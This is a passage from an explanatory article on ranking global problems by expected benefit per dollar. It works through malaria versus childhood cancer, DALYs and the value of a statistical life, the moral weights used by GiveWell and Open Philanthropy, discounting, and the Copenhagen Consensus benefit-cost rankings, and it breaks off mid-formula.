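# Ranking global problems by expected benefit per dollar, and the objection that any one threat is only one among many

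## What is being ranked, and why anyone ranks it

Global priority setting tries to compare the world's problems, or the available solutions to them, by how much good an extra dollar would do. It draws on welfare economics, health economics and moral philosophy, and philanthropists often call it cause prioritization. People attempt it because governments, foundations and private donors have much less money than the world's problems could absorb, and a dollar spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. People choose between problems whether or not they rank them. A donor who gives to cancer research after a relative's diagnosis, for example, does not give that money to something else.

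### Malaria or childhood cancer

A donor who wants to save children's lives might be choosing between malaria prevention in sub-Saharan Africa and cancer treatment in a rich country. According to the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that assigns deaths to their causes, malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, or 67.5 in every 100,000. Tumours killed about 7,420 people of the same ages in high-income countries, or 3.1 in every 100,000. allAfrica's *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine* (2026) estimates that malaria killed 579,000 people of all ages across Africa in 2024.

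The costs differ even more than the tolls. A season of preventive malaria medicine costs roughly $5 to $6.50 per child. *Healthcare costs of cancer among children, adolescents, and young adults* (Nabukalu, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), a review of 30 studies, reports that cancer care in the first year after diagnosis averaged about $35,000 per child in Chile and over $130,000 in Canada. The Canadian sum would protect at least 20,000 African children from malaria for a season. If that is the best other use of the money, then that protection is the opportunity cost of the cancer treatment.

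Most of the 20,000 protected children would have survived the season without any medicine, so protecting them saves far fewer than 20,000 lives. The donor needs to know the expected benefit, which is the sum of each possible benefit multiplied by its probability. GiveWell (2024), a charity evaluator that recommends and funds global health programmes, published such a calculation for a grant in Nigeria, scaled to a donation of $3,000.

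Delivering one monthly course of the medicine costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses. A child needs 4.4 courses on average to cover the rainy months when malaria spreads, so this is enough for 498 children. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among those children and the older ones around them, who also benefit because there is less malaria to catch. About 70 percent of the deaths, or 2.9, would fall in the high season. The medicine prevents 46 percent of those, or 1.3. GiveWell then subtracts 0.3 because other funders tend to move some of their money elsewhere when somebody is already paying. That leaves one life saved for $3,000. This figure is the sum of small reductions in risk across hundreds of children, so nobody will be able to identify a particular child who was saved.

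The result is a cost-effectiveness figure, the amount of good done per dollar, in whatever unit the good is measured. GiveWell has usually estimated that its top charities save a life for between $3,000 and $5,500. Calculating a comparable figure for childhood cancer requires some assumptions, and these are generous to treatment. Suppose that every untreated child would die, that treatment saves four in five (five-year survival in rich countries is above 80 percent), and that care costs nothing after the first year. Then $130,000 saves 0.8 of a life on average, so saving one life costs about $160,000, roughly fifty times the low end of GiveWell's range.

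One objection to this comparison is that the cancer patient faces near-certain death, while each child who takes the malaria medicine faces only a small risk. Expected benefit already allows for that, because it treats reducing the risk of death for 500 children by 1 in 500 each as equal to saving one life. Someone who thinks an identified child has a special claim to rescue will reject that equation, but their disagreement is about values rather than arithmetic. A second objection is that a child who escapes malaria in Nigeria still faces more dangers than a child in Canada, and will probably die younger. This is true, and it is a reason to count years of life instead of lives, but life expectancy in Canada is nowhere near fifty times that in Nigeria. The evidence for the medicine is also less consistent than the worked example suggests. Trials found that it cuts malaria cases by about 75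 percent, but GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) cites a large study of programmes in ordinary use that found a reduction of only 25 to 55 percent. Halving the effect would double the cost of saving a life to $6,000, still a small fraction of $160,000. GiveWell calls its own numbers "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to detect large differences, such as this one.

A more serious problem is that $160,000 describes the average return, the total good divided by the total bill, for care that the Canadian health system already provides. A donor needs the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar. If a hospital already treats every child with a diagnosis, a gift of $130,000 does not pay for another child's chemotherapy. It pays for something extra, perhaps more nurses or part of a drug trial, which might do more good than the average or less. For malaria,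 GiveWell tries to get from an average to a marginal figure by making a deduction for other funders. It puts the chance that another funder would have stepped in at 10 to 65 percent, depending on the place, and lowers its estimates by 7 to 51 percent as a result. GiveWell admits that these are guesses, but leaving them out would amount to assuming that no other funder would have stepped in.

Estimates for malaria medicine can draw on trials, but estimates for research or lobbying depend mostly on the probabilities assigned to success. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, gives the example of a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner does no good unless regulators validate it, other regulators use it in countries with a lead problem, and those regulators then get the lead out of the paint. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* multiplies its best guesses for each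 step and estimates a gain of about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, or about $15 per healthy year. Failure may well be the most likely single outcome, but this method values a 10 percent chance of a return of 30,000 as much as a near-certain return of 3,000.

A funder can use lives saved per dollar to choose between two ways of saving children, but not between malaria medicine and an irrigation canal, because a canal produces crops. Economists make such projects comparable by putting a money value on all their benefits. The benefit-cost ratio is the money value of a project's benefits divided by its cost, both discounted to the present so that later sums count for less (at 5 percent a year, $100 due in three years counts as $86.38 today). The economist Nancy Stokey (2006), in *Giving Aid Effectively*, illustrates the method with five imaginary projects that cost $10 million each.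 Their benefits are worth $200 million, $120 million, $90 million, $30 million and $8 million, so their ratios are 20, 12, 9, 3 and 0.8. A funder with $10 million should choose the project with a ratio of 20, and a funder with $20 million should add the one with a ratio of 12. The project with a ratio of 0.8 costs more than its benefits are worth, so even a funder with money to spare should not fund it. A ranking by lives per dollar can't show whether a project is worth its cost, because it puts no money value on a life.

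A panel of economists that included Stokey valued saving a life at roughly $100,000 in places where people earn $1,000 a year. At that value, GiveWell's figure of $3,000 per life saved gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 33. Choosing a different value would change the ratio but not the cost per life saved.

### The size of a problem and the value of the next dollar

The size of a problem is the amount of harm it does, in deaths, illness or lost income. How much money it should get also depends on whether anyone can reduce that harm, and at what price, so the biggest problem should not necessarily get the most.

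Cost-effectiveness depends on both the solution and the place. Treating childhood cancer looked like a poor buy in Canada but a good one in Egypt. In *Cost-effectiveness of childhood cancer treatment in Egypt*, Soliman, Oke and colleagues (2022) followed 8,886 children at one large hospital, where the median cost over three years was $19,799 and 73 percent of the children survived for five years. They calculated a cost of $1,384 for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted, a DALY being one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. That is half of Egypt's annual output per person, which makes the treatment "very cost-effective" by a World Health Organization rule of thumb. The cost per DALY averted varied widely by cancer, from about a tenth of annual output per person to 1.6 times that output.

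However, the rule of thumb compares the price with national income, not with what else the money could do. The standard in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) is that a health grant should buy a year of healthy life for $100 or less. The Egyptian treatment costs about fourteen times as much per year of healthy life, though this comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different models. A treatment can be well worth its cost and still do less good per dollar than the alternatives.

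Even a good solution to a big problem can be a bad use of the next dollar. Suppose disease A kills a million people a year and disease B kills 20,000. Each has one programme, which starts with the people who are cheapest to save and then moves on to those who cost more.

| Money for the programme | Lives saved, disease A | Lives saved, disease B |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 5,000 | 1,000 |
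| Second $10 million | 2,000 | 400 |
| Third $10 million | 500 | 100 |
| Fourth $10 million | 100 | 20 |

Suppose that donors have already put $30 million into disease A and nothing into disease B. Disease A is fifty times bigger. Its programme is also better, saving five times as many people at every level of funding, and has saved 7,500 lives so far, or 250 per million dollars. Yet the next $10 million would save 100 people from disease A and 1,000 from disease B. A donor who goes by the size of the disease, the quality of the programme or its past results will choose disease A, and 900 more people will die than if the donor had chosen disease B. The next $10 million would save the same number of people from either disease, 100, only after disease B has received $20 million.

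Size still matters. If nobody had funded disease A yet, it would have been the right choice by a wide margin, and big problems can often absorb more money before the returns fall. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the organisation has given size more weight over the past decade. It also notes that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. That is a reason to suspect that the next research dollar would go further on tuberculosis, but it isn't proof, because money per death is another average and the next tuberculosis project could achieve nothing.

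Two changes in 2026 illustrate falling returns. In July, Coefficient Giving relaxed its standard from a year of healthy life for every $50 to one for every $100. It expected much more money in the coming years, from its main backers and from other donors, and it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Malaria was still as deadly and the medicine still worked as well, but with more money to spend, the funder expected to go past the best opportunities on its list to ones that were only very good. Much of the expected money depends on volatile assets, and Coefficient Giving concedes that it may never arrive. Earlier that year, GiveWell, which measures programmes against the good done by giving cash to very poor people, had lowered its minimum from 8 times that benchmark to 6 times. It estimates that the change may allow around $90 million in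 grants that it might not otherwise have made. Most of its grants are still well above the minimum, so a donor who judged the next grant by the average one would expect too much.

### Who does the ranking

The Copenhagen Consensus Center is a think tank that ranks solutions by benefit-cost ratio. According to its *Our story*, it grew out of a Danish government institute for cost-benefit analysis, and at its first conference, in 2004, a panel of economists ranked ways of helping the world with a hypothetical $50 billion. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving direct actual money. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving began as a project inside GiveWell and later operated as Open Philanthropy. According to its *Custom grant portfolios*,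 it has conducted more than 5,000 grant investigations since 2012 and directed over $4 billion to grantees. Governments also use cost-benefit analysis, for example on flood defences and safety rules, though often for one project at a time. Not everyone has welcomed the practice. Stokey complained that even aid agencies with no political agenda sometimes treated systematic comparison of projects as heresy.

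### The objection to campaigning for one threat

Many people who care about global problems try to steer other people's money, and the opportunity cost of doing so is whatever those people would otherwise have done with it. abrahamrowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, argues that this alternative use often matters more than the merits of what they promote. For example, persuading a donor to move $1 million from a programme that saves 200 lives to one that saves 250 gains 50 lives. Moving the same sum from a programme that saves 10 to one that saves 150 gains 140, although the money ends up in a less effective programme than in the first case.

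Single-cause advocacy is campaigning for resources for one problem without comparing it with others. The objection to it starts from a remark in *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) that a climate catastrophe is "only one of a number of catastrophes" that could do major damage on a global scale. A campaigner may therefore prove that a threat is real and grave without showing that the next dollar should go to it, since the same dollar could go towards another threat or malaria medicine. According to the objection, if one of those other uses would do more good, a successful campaign leaves the world worse off than a failed one would have, even if all the campaign's claims were true.

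## Putting lives, health and income into one unit

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives three very rough estimates of what a $10,000 donation could do. It could double what 15 very poor people consume for a year, correct clubfoot (a deformity from birth that makes walking painful) in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Better data would make these estimates more precise, but to judge which result is best, a donor would still have to decide how bad a disability is compared with death and how much income a year of health is worth.

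### How a DALY is built

The DALY combines death and disability by adding the years of life that people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill. Researchers first multiply each year of illness by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A man who dies at 65 instead of 75 loses 10 DALYs, and someone who spends ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 loses 2. The Global Burden of Disease study gives chickenpox a weight of 0.006 and severe malaria 0.113. GiveWell (2025) uses 0.237 for clubfoot in both feet, so fifty years of it amount to a loss of about 12 healthy years.

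The weights are judgements that depend on who makes them. According to Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?*, the weights for major depression and blindness fell when surveys of the general public replaced panels of experts, while those for chronic back pain and amputation rose. DALYs also leave out the grief of a dead child's parents and the burden on people who care for the sick.

Counting the years lost to a death requires an estimate of how long the person would otherwise have lived. In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) compared three figures for a young child who dies of malaria in Kenya. The Global Burden of Disease study assumes a life expectancy of 88 for everyone, so it counts at least 84 lost years. Kenya's own life tables give 68. GiveWell's values for deaths at different ages, converted into DALYs, imply 51. The highest figure treats a death as equally bad wherever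 it happens, which makes sense for measuring the world's burden of disease. But a funder needs to know how long the children it saves will live, and those children are probably poorer and less healthy than the average Kenyan. Open Philanthropy thought even 68 seemed high and switched to the GiveWell-based figure.

### What people will pay for safety

To weigh health against income, economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. Some studies infer this amount from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, while others ask people how much they would pay to reduce their risk.

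Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, asked 1,820 poor people in Ghana and Kenya what they would pay to lower their risk of dying. Interviewers described a disease that kills 20 in every 1,000 people who catch it over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would lower the risk by 5 in 1,000. Respondents would pay an average of $393, adjusted for local prices, in small instalments. It takes 200 such reductions to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life for this group is 200 times $393, or about $78,600, though nobody named that price for their own life. On the same price basis, respondents each consumed about $750 a year. When the estimates are spread over the years they could expect to live, a year of life is valued at 3.9 to 5.3 times a year's consumption.

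Estimates from other studies vary widely. In rich countries, people tend to value a year of life at 2.5 to 4 times their yearly income, according to Open Philanthropy. In poorer countries, most estimates fall between 0.5 and 10 times. One study in rural Bangladesh found 0.62 and one in China found about 7. Analyses of the Ghana and Kenya survey also differ, and an earlier one put a year of life at only 2.1 to 3.8 times yearly income.

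Because direct studies are scarce, analysts often scale down a rich country's figure. An American's statistical life is worth about 160 times yearly income. If the value falls in proportion to income, it is also 160 times income for someone a hundred times poorer. Some guidelines prefer a steeper rule, under which the value falls a thousandfold when income falls a hundredfold. That would leave 16 times income, but the guidelines set a floor of 20. Redfern and colleagues found a value more than double what the steeper rule predicts for people as poor as their respondents.

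Their survey has problems of its own. A medicine that removes twice as much risk should be worth roughly twice as much. Yet people who first heard about a reduction of 10 in 1,000 offered an average of $668, only 48 percent more than the $452 offered by people who first heard about 5 in 1,000. These averages exclude the 37 percent of respondents who seemed confused by small probabilities. The answers also depended strongly on the form of the question. Respondents would pay about 1.2 times as much to protect a child under five as to protect themselves. But when interviewers asked them to choose programmes for their whole community, their choices implied that saving a young child was worth about nine times as much as saving an adult aged 19 to 40.

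About 38 percent of respondents refused the trade altogether, always choosing the programme that saved more children, even when the alternative was cash grants for 10,000 households. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, by IDinsight, the research organisation that ran the survey, describes a second attempt in 2025 with new techniques meant to draw out more realistic answers. The techniques did not make the answers more consistent, and roughly a quarter of respondents still said no number of cash grants would persuade them. People who refused may believe no amount of income can outweigh a child's life. But the people in the first survey had also named finite sums for medicine that would protect their own children, so some of the refusals may be a reaction to the question.

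### Open Philanthropy's common unit

Open Philanthropy used this evidence to build a single scale. One unit is the good done by giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, which was roughly American output per person when the organisation chose it. The scale assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1 percent raise is worth the same to everyone. A dollar is therefore worth 100 times as much to a person living on $500 a year as to a person living on $50,000. If w people each have their income raised by a fraction z for y years, the value in units is

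v = 50,000 × w × ln(1 + z) × y

Doubling one person's income for a year means setting w, z and y all to 1. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the result is about 35,000 units, whatever the person earned before. The score of 100 units per dollar for very poor people strictly applies only to small gifts, because each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A $500 grant to someone living on $500 a year doubles their income, which produces about 35,000 units, or 70 per dollar.

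The scale gives a healthy year of life 100,000 units, almost three times the value of a doubled income. In 2021, Open Philanthropy doubled the figure from 50,000, partly because of the survey in Ghana and Kenya and partly because of research on life satisfaction. That research suggested that a very poor person's income would have to rise about 64-fold to double their reported satisfaction. Taken literally, it supported a value near 200,000. The organisation chose 100,000 partly to stay close to GiveWell and partly to avoid a big change that it might have to reverse, and called any exact choice "fairly arbitrary".

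Suppose a programme gains 60 healthy years for $5,000. Its benefits are worth 60 × 100,000, or 6 million units, and dividing by the cost gives 1,200 units per dollar. Giving cash to someone living on $500 a year scores 100 units per dollar. The programme would have passed the funding bar of about 1,000 that Open Philanthropy set in 2021. The bar is the funder's estimate of what its last dollar will achieve, so it should spend the money elsewhere if a grant scores lower.

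The margin over the bar depends heavily on the assumptions. At the old value of 50,000 per healthy year, the same programme scores 600. If the 60 years represent the life of one Kenyan child, the score falls to 1,020 with GiveWell's figure of 51 years and rises to at least 1,680 with the Global Burden of Disease figure. Open Philanthropy was not confident that either its bar or its grant estimates were right to within a factor of two. A score of 1,200 is therefore good evidence that the programme beats cash, but not good evidence that it beats another programme scoring 1,000.

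The bar has also changed a lot. It was 100 before 2019, on the reasoning that cash grants would always be an alternative. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), it reached about 2,100 in 2023, after the funder's assets had fallen and it had found better uses for its money, and then slipped to 2,000. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a change from $50 to $100 per healthy year, which brought the bar back to about 1,000. The programme in the example costs $83 per healthy year, so it would have failed at the start of 2026 but would pass now.

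Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework*, objected that in practice the method weighs only two outcomes, more income and more years of life. A programme that mainly relieves loneliness, or gives women control over when they have children, will score badly unless somebody converts that effect into income or health.

### GiveWell's moral weights

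GiveWell uses a scale on which doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1. Preventing a year of disability, adjusted for severity, is worth 2.3. The value of preventing a death is 84 for a newborn, peaks at 134 for children aged five to nine, and falls to 86 at forty and 12 after eighty.

These weights give an answer to the $10,000 question. Doubling the consumption of 15 people is worth 15. Preventing a lifetime of clubfoot is worth 30, so eight children make 240. Preventing the death of a child aged one to four is worth 127, so two make 254. Malaria medicine and clubfoot treatment are too close to separate, given how rough the estimates are. Cash comes far behind, and a donor would have to value extra consumption about 17 times as highly as GiveWell does to put it first. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to cash, because it ignores any benefit to the neighbours who sell things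 to the recipients.)

In early 2019, GiveWell's weights came from the personal views of its staff, and a child's death counted for 48 and an adult's for 85. The Ghana and Kenya survey led GiveWell to set both at 100. That survey could not show how the value should vary with each year of age, so in 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors and based the shape of the present curve on their answers. The exact values for particular ages, such as newborns and forty-year-olds, therefore depend on the views of people who will never need the programmes. GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and a work in progress.

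Even so, the two funders' values are close. GiveWell's 2.3 doublings for a year of disability come to 1.6 units of log income, and Open Philanthropy's 100,000 comes to 2, or 25 percent more. The funders disagree much more about evidence. Coefficient Giving reports that when researchers from both organisations assessed some of its grants in 2025, their results differed roughly threefold, mostly on riskier work such as research and policy. After allowing for both kinds of disagreement, Coefficient Giving estimates that its bar of 1,000 corresponds to about 4.5 times GiveWell's cash benchmark, below the 6 times that GiveWell now requires.

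### Whose income counts

The Copenhagen Consensus Center expresses everything in money. For its 2012 project, researchers valued a DALY at both $1,000 and $5,000 (Lomborg, 2013, *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place*). The programme that gains 60 healthy years for $5,000 would have a benefit-cost ratio of 12 at the lower value and 60 at the higher. Using the same two values for every problem kept the results comparable. For a later history of global problems, the Center instead let the value vary between countries and advised researchers to use output per person as a guide.

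Valuing a healthy year of life more highly where incomes are higher can change which lives a ranking favours. In a hypothetical poor country, output is $1,000 per person and a healthy year costs $500. In a hypothetical rich country, output is $50,000 per person and a healthy year costs $10,000. If each healthy year is worth one year's output per person, the ratio of benefit to cost is 2 in the poor country and 5 in the rich one. The rich country ranks higher, although the same money would buy twenty times as many healthy years in the poor one.

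Neither funder counts a poor person's life as worth less. GiveWell's weights vary with a person's age but not their income, and Open Philanthropy values a healthy year at 100,000 units everywhere. Open Philanthropy's scale still allows for the fact that poor people pay less for safety. Giving $10 each to 100 people who live on $500 a year costs $1,000 and is worth about 100,000 units, the same as one healthy year. Doing as much good for 100 people who live on $50,000 a year takes $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. In both cases, the total equals two years' income for one recipient. Poor people pay less for safety because each dollar matters more to them, so the smaller payment does not mean that their lives are worth less.

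Values that rise with income are useful when a government spends its own residents' taxes. If people in a poor country would give up at most $1,000 for a healthy year, a government that taxes them $2,000 to provide one has made them worse off by their own standards. This reasoning doesn't apply to a foreign donor choosing between countries, because the poor country's residents aren't paying. However, richer people seem willing to give up more years of income for a year of life, which complicates the equal-value approach. Open Philanthropy considered values from 2 to 6 units of log income for rich countries. At the top of that range, a healthy year in a rich country would count three times as much as one in a poor country.

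### Benefits that arrive later

At a discount rate of r a year, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t dollars today. The table shows the effect on a dollar fifty years away and on three imaginary projects. For each dollar spent, the treatment project returns $10 after one year and the climate project returns $100 after fifty. The last column is for a child whose life is saved and who then lives 60 more healthy years.

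| Discount rate | $1 in fifty years | Treatment project | Climate project | 60 healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 cents | $9.71 | $22.81 | 27.7 years |
| 5 percent | 9 cents | $9.52 | $8.72 | 18.9 years |
| 8 percent | 2 cents | $9.26 | $2.13 | 12.4 years |

The climate project is more than twice as good as the treatment project at a discount rate of 3 percent, slightly worse at 5 percent and less than a quarter as good at 8 percent. The two are equal at about 4.8 percent. High rates favour problems where money helps quickly, such as hunger or untreated illness. Low rates make nearly every project look better, but Lomborg notes that education and global warming gain most. The OECD adds that nuclear power and disease eradication are also sensitive to the rate. The choice of rate has also helped determine where climate policy stands in the Copenhagen rankings.

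Most of the years gained by saving a child's life are decades away. An analyst who discounts health as well as money at 5 percent a year counts 60 years as 19, so the benefit-cost ratio falls from 12 to 3.8. Some early DALY figures included this kind of discounting, so old and new totals for the same disease may not be comparable.

In 2012 the Copenhagen economists used a discount rate of 6 percent, a common recommendation for development projects, and 3 percent for comparison. The 2023 Copenhagen Consensus project used 8 percent. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center, environmental assessments most often use 3 percent and public budgets 5 or 6.

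The case for discounting at a market rate is that the money could be invested instead. At 5 percent, $100 grows to about $1,147 in fifty years. If a project spends $100 today to give people $500 in fifty years, those people would do better if somebody invested the money and gave them the proceeds. A low discount rate hides this opportunity cost. The argument is strong for a road or a power station over twenty years. It weakens over longer periods, because few institutions could promise to hold the money for people not yet born and then keep that promise, and because money can't compensate a child who has died in the meantime.

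The ethical case starts from the idea that suffering is equally bad whenever it happens. Money can still be discounted, because an extra dollar will do people in fifty years less good if they are richer. Economists often write the rate as r = δ + ηg, where δ is the discount for delay alone, g is the yearly growth of income, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, η is 1, so somebody who sets δ at zero and expects 2 percent growth should use a rate of 2 percent. With the same growth, setting δ at 1 percent and η at 2 gives a rate of 5 percent. People who reject market rates can therefore still disagree by enough to reverse a ranking.

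The growth term justifies discounting dollars but not healthy years. If a year of health is worth the same to rich and poor people today, it should not count for less in future just because people will be richer. The remaining reasons to discount healthy years are δ and the chance that the benefit never arrives. GiveWell allows for that chance because circumstances might change and make a programme ineffective. Anyone who gives future generations equal weight will want δ to be close to zero, because even 1 percent a year reduces the value of a healthy year two centuries away to about a seventh of one today.

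*We should value income doublings equally across time* makes a separate criticism of how GiveWell treats income over time. It points out that GiveWell and Founders Pledge, another organisation that advises donors, set η at 1 when they compare programmes but at 1.59 or more when they compare years within a programme. With η at 1, doubling a person's income is worth the same whatever they earn. With η at 1.59, once a person's income has grown from $500 to $1,000, doubling it is worth only about two-thirds as much as before. A model that uses both values can therefore rate doubling the income of someone on $2,500 today above doubling the first person's income later, when it has reached $1,000.

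## Ranking solutions by benefit-cost ratio: the Copenhagen Consensus

The Copenhagen Consensus is a series of exercises in which economists compare solutions to unrelated problems by their benefit-cost ratios. Bjørn Lomborg organised the first, which ended with a ranking in 2004. The Copenhagen Consensus Center has since run two more global rounds, reviewed the United Nations' development targets and, in 2023, recommended twelve policies. The exercises rank solutions rather than problems, so they compare a plan to hand out bed nets against malaria with a plan to tax carbon to limit climate change.

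### From a long list to a ranking

In 2004, the organisers asked eight economists how they would spend a hypothetical $50 billion over five years to improve the world. Stokey, who sat on the panel, describes how the economists cut a long list of global problems to ten, including climate change, communicable diseases, civil conflict and malnutrition. For each problem, a specialist wrote a paper proposing solutions, with costs and benefits where the evidence allowed, and two other specialists each wrote comments on it. The panel read all thirty documents and spent five days in Copenhagen discussing them with the specialists.

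Stokey points out that if the ratios had been accurate, the panel would only have had to sort them. But only about half of the roughly thirty serious proposals came with a ratio, and those ratios were based on different assumptions. The ratio of 39 for malaria control was calculated by valuing a year of life at one year's income, while the panel thought five years' income was closer to what people would pay. One author proposed a new kind of bond to protect poorer countries from currency crises, and estimated yearly costs of $0.5 billion and benefits of $107 billion, a ratio of 214. Nobody had ever tried it. Stokey thought the true ratio could be zero, and the panel left the proposal unranked.

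Each economist adjusted the ratios as they saw fit and ranked as many proposals as they felt able to judge. The combined list had 17 entries. HIV/AIDS control came first, with an authors' ratio of 43, followed by vitamin and mineral supplements (36), freer trade (24) and malaria control. According to the Copenhagen Consensus (2005), the panel allocated $27 billion to HIV/AIDS, $12 billion to malnutrition and $13 billion to malaria, slightly more than the budget in total. Freer trade needed hardly any money. The last three places went to climate proposals, which the Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus Priority Proposals* lists as "bad". The Danish government later spent millions more on HIV/AIDS projects, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center.

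In 2008, a new panel considered more than 50 solutions with a budget of $75 billion and ranked vitamin and mineral supplements first. HIV/AIDS prevention ranked lower than before because others had made progress on it since 2004, according to Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently*.

### What the panel adds to the ratios

The 2012 round is the best documented. Five economists, four of them Nobel laureates, ranked ways to spend $75 billion over four years. They considered 39 proposals and 14 critical papers, and the organisers took the median of their individual rankings. The combined list had thirty proposals, and the budget covered the first sixteen. The table shows some of the results Lomborg published.

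| Proposal | Authors' ratio | Rank | Money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better nutrition for young children | at least 30 | 1 | $3 billion |
| Subsidy for malaria drugs | 35 | 2 | $300 million |
| Wider childhood vaccination | 20 | 3 | $1 billion |
| Research on higher crop yields | 16 | 6 | $2 billion |
| Hepatitis B vaccination | 10 | 9 | $120 million |
| Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | about 1,000 | 12 | $1 billion |
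| Research on green energy | 3 to 11 | 17 | none |
| Flood walls around communities | 60 | 23 | none |

Sorting by ratio alone would have put the research on reflecting sunlight first and the flood walls second. The panel judged the walls very uncertain and slow to plan and build, and thought each site needed its own decision. The ratio for reflecting sunlight compares the cost of research with the damage that a working technology might prevent, so it depends on the research succeeding and on governments using the results. The panel still funded the research, but it trusted the evidence on child nutrition more. It also merged overlapping proposals. Crop research had appeared in the papers on both hunger and biodiversity, because higher yields mean farmers clear less forest, and the panel counted both benefits together.

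This judgement makes the list more sensible but harder to check, because nobody outside the panel can tell how much each economist marked down each ratio. Using the median also hides disagreement. In 2004, three members rated a guest-worker programme good or fair, but it was classed as bad in the combined list. Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between proposals are. In 2012, village wells with hand pumps came 16th and received $1.89 billion a year, while green energy research came 17th and received nothing, though the panel may have thought them almost equally good.

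Proposals without good numbers tend to drop out of the rankings. The 2004 ranking includes nothing on education, although Stokey reports a rough calculation that abolishing primary school fees in Uganda would return 20 times its cost. Leaving out poorly measured proposals keeps wild guesses out of a ranking, but it also favours problems that researchers have studied well.

### The UN targets and *Best Things First*

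In 2015, the United Nations adopted 169 development targets for 2030, covering issues from hunger to marine life. The Copenhagen Consensus Center reviewed them and produced a guide to the best 19. The center claims on its website that concentrating on those 19 would do as much good as doubling or quadrupling foreign aid.

The Copenhagen Consensus Center returned to the targets in 2023, halfway to the deadline, and looked for large-scale policies that would return at least $15 for every dollar. Some earlier favourites no longer qualified. Expanding mobile phone coverage had a ratio of 17 in 2015, but by 2023 so many people had coverage that the Center expected further spending to return much less than $15 per dollar. Twelve policies met the threshold, and Lomborg presented them in a book, *Best Things First*. They cover tuberculosis, malaria, childhood vaccination, maternal and newborn health,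 chronic diseases, nutrition, education, agricultural research, land rights, trade, skilled migration and online systems for government purchasing. No panel ranked the policies this time, and they are in no particular order.

The policies would cost an average of $41 billion a year until 2030, including $6 billion for non-monetary burdens such as the time mothers spend taking children to be vaccinated. The claimed benefits are $2.1 trillion a year, or about $52 per dollar. The economics blog Conversable Economist breaks this down into $1.1 trillion in economic gains and 4.2 million lives saved, so the lives must account for the other $1 trillion, or about $240,000 each. Benefit-cost ratios for individual policies include more than 100 for vaccination, 48 for bed nets, 33 for agricultural research, 23 for chronic diseases and 20 for skilled migration.

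*Copenhagen Consensus Center’s best investment papers*, a post on a forum about effective giving, compares the twelve ratios, which range from 18 to 125, with an estimate of 2.4 for cash given to poor households in Kenya. The post puts GiveWell's minimum, which has since fallen, at 10 times cash, or a ratio of about 24. Eight of the twelve policies exceed that ratio, and the post counts the other four as similar. The comparison is rough because GiveWell uses different moral weights and makes its own deductions for weak evidence.

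In October 2025, the Copenhagen Consensus Center (2025) was still promoting the same twelve policies and repeating the claim of 4.2 million lives. Lomborg (2026), in *12 cost-effective ways to help the world’s poorest*, argued that governments should concentrate on them because only 18 percent of the UN targets were on track. A reprint of the column in The Namibian, *How to Help the World’s Poor Most in 2026*, adds that aid fell by 9 percent in 2024 and probably by another 9 to 17 percent in 2025. Lomborg still promises an average return of more than $50 per dollar, but that figure comes from studies that measured the gain from expanding programmes. If donors are cutting those programmes, the next dollar may go towards preventing a loss instead, and the studies did not estimate that return.

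### Taking one ratio apart

The figure of 48 for bed nets comes from *An Investment Case for the Scale-up and Use of Insecticide-Treated Nets* (Shretta and Ngwafor Anye, 2023), which compares two scenarios for the 29 African countries with the most malaria. In one, malaria programmes stay at their 2019 level until 2030. In the other, coverage and use of insecticide-treated nets rise by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 90 percent.

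A delivered net costs $2.68, or $3.90 with a newer insecticide for mosquitoes that have become resistant to the usual one. Three in ten nets would be the newer kind, so the average cost is about $3.05. The programme also pays for campaigns to get people to hang up the nets and sleep under them. The extra spending grows from $416 million in 2023 to $1.4 billion in 2030, for a total of $5.7 billion when discounted at 8 percent a year.

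A computer model of malaria transmission then estimates the effect, assuming that nets prevent 40 percent of bites. The programme would reduce total cases over the eight years from 4.17 billion to 3.10 billion and deaths from 4.82 million to 3.49 million, saving about 1.34 million lives.

To put a money value on those lives, Shretta and Ngwafor Anye scaled down the American value of a statistical life by the steeper rule for poorer countries:

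value of a statistical life = 160 × local income × √(local income ÷ American income)

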